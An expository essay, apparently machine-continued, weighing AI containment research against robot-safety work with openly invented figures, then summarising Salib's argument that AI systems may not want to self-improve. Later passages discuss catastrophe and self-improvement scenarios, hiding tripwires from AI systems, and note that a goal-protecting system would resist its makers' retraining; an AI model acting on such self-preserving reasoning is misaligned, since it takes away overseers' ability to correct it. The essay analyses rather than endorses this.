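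The effect of computing delay depends on where it occurs. If a program reviews ten movements in each task and spends 0.2 seconds on each, a 20-second task takes 22 seconds. The factory produces about 9% less, but nobody is in more danger as long as the robot can stop without waiting for the program. If the program shares a processor with the camera system that detects people, it might lengthen that system's delay from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. A walking person would then get almost half a metre closer before the robot reacted. A second processor would probably be cheaper than the extra floor space needed to keep people at a safe distance.

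Specialists are harder to add than processors. A project may have only one engineer who can approve a stop circuit. Suppose she has 30 days, the guards and interlocks need 20, and the paperwork for a learned safety function needs 15. She is five days short, and hiring someone skilled at tricking language models won't help, because that person can't approve the circuit. But if the new hire runs the attack tests, which the engineer would not have done anyway, the tests take none of her time.

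### How much displacement is too much

A simple calculation shows when robots lose overall. Let a unit of effort be one person's work for a year, and suppose that a unit of containment work prevents 0.5 robot injuries while a unit of robot-safety work prevents 2. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either. If a share s of each containment unit comes from robot safety, the number of robot injuries prevented per unit is

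0.5 − 2s

This is zero when s is 0.25, so robots become less safe overall if more than 25% of the containment effort is taken from robot safety work. The table gives the results for 100 units of containment work.

| Share taken from robot safety | Injuries that containment prevents | Injuries that the lost work would have prevented | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 fewer injuries |
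| 10% | 50 | 20 | 30 fewer |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | No change |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 more |
| 100% | 50 | 200 | 150 more |

More generally, if a unit of containment work prevents *a* injuries and a unit of robot-safety work prevents *b*, containment work makes robots safer overall as long as less than *a/b* of its effort comes from robot safety. This threshold varies greatly between safeguards. Work on hiding tripwires from an AI system prevents almost no robot injuries, so it makes robots less safe overall if it takes even a little effort from robot safety. If a unit of work on approving updates for home robots prevented 1.5 injuries and a unit of robot-safety work prevented 2, the threshold would be 75%.

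The value of b should reflect the specific work the company gives up, whose benefit can be far from the average. If a factory cancels a poster campaign that prevented 0.1 injuries per unit, robots become safer overall even if all the containment effort comes from that campaign. If it cancels lockout training that prevented 10 per unit, the threshold falls to 5%. A manager who has to make cuts should ask which task will go undone, because the overall percentage can hide a very harmful cut.

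Containment work can also lead to more work on robot safety. If concern about advanced AI persuades a company to expand its whole safety department, each unit of containment work might come with an extra tenth of a unit of robot safety work. That would prevent another 0.2 injuries, for a total of 0.7. There is currently no more evidence for this optimistic estimate than for a 25% loss.

### Counting a catastrophe

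The calculation leaves out the main reason for containment research, which is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each unit of containment effort is taken from robot safety and leads to 1.5 more robot injuries. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and count each death as no worse than one injury. The containment work would make up for the extra injuries if each unit reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 in a billion.

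Nobody can measure such a small change in probability. A supporter of containment can assume a larger one and conclude that the research matters more than preventing almost any number of crushed hands, while a sceptic can assume zero. Some containment work might increase the danger, for example by making a company too confident in a weak safeguard.

The possible benefit is still a serious reason to fund containment research, but the money need not come from robot safety, since a funder could take it from something less useful. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should give that as the reason, because a factory that pays for containment research to prevent crushed hands may be funding the wrong work.

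### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

The benefit also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and many catastrophe scenarios begin with an AI system that improves itself. The usual argument is that a capable system will try to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a system would often have good reason not to.

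He argues that an AI system that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem people worry about with AI, which is that the successor might not share its goals. Suppose a system was rewarded in training for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a better version with the same rewards, but the new version finds that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. By the first system's standards this is a disaster, because the new version will use up the metal without bending it.

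Exact copies don't fully solve the problem. If the system's goal is to bend as much metal as it can itself, each copy will have the same goal for itself and compete with the original. Faster hardware would be less risky, but Salib points out that building it would take many real-world actions, which people might notice.

Whether a system would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making an improved version keep the original's goals. Salib works through all six possible orders.

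| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, preserve goals | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, preserve goals, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, preserve goals | Waits until it can preserve its goals | Low |
| Recognise risk, preserve goals, improve | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low |
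| Preserve goals, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Preserve goals, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the abilities will probably appear in order of difficulty, which is one of the low-danger orders: recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then preserving goals. He also argues that AI systems that all wanted to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to prevent a race. He predicts that progress will slow for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get their way.

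AI systems that would choose not to improve themselves may be improved anyway, which is the main weakness in applying Salib's argument to current research. At Anthropic, people direct the research and AI assistance makes it faster, so the models improve whether or not any of them would choose to. Salib accepts that people could build dangerously capable systems without any AI deciding to improve itself. He also assumes that the system has fairly stable goals it wants to protect. A robot that finds a better way to practise gripping cups may have no such goals, and so no reason to avoid improving itself.

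If Salib is right about systems that protect their goals, research on self-improvement would lose some of its value, but containment research on getting a system to accept correction could become more valuable. A system that refuses to change itself because its goals might change has the same reason to resist its makers' attempts to retrain it.

Salib still wants governments to regulate AI, but to concentrate on other dangers, such as hacking, deception and the misuse of AI to make weapons. He also warns that rules aimed at unlikely scenarios waste resources and may cause people to overlook more likely ones, which is an argument that one kind of AI safety work can displace another.

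Salib's argument could considerably change the estimated value of preventing a catastrophe. If two thirds of that value came from stopping AI systems that choose to improve themselves, and his argument halved the estimated chance that systems would do so, the total would fall by a third. The 25% threshold for robots would stay the same, because a robot can crush a hand whether or not an AI system would choose to improve itself.
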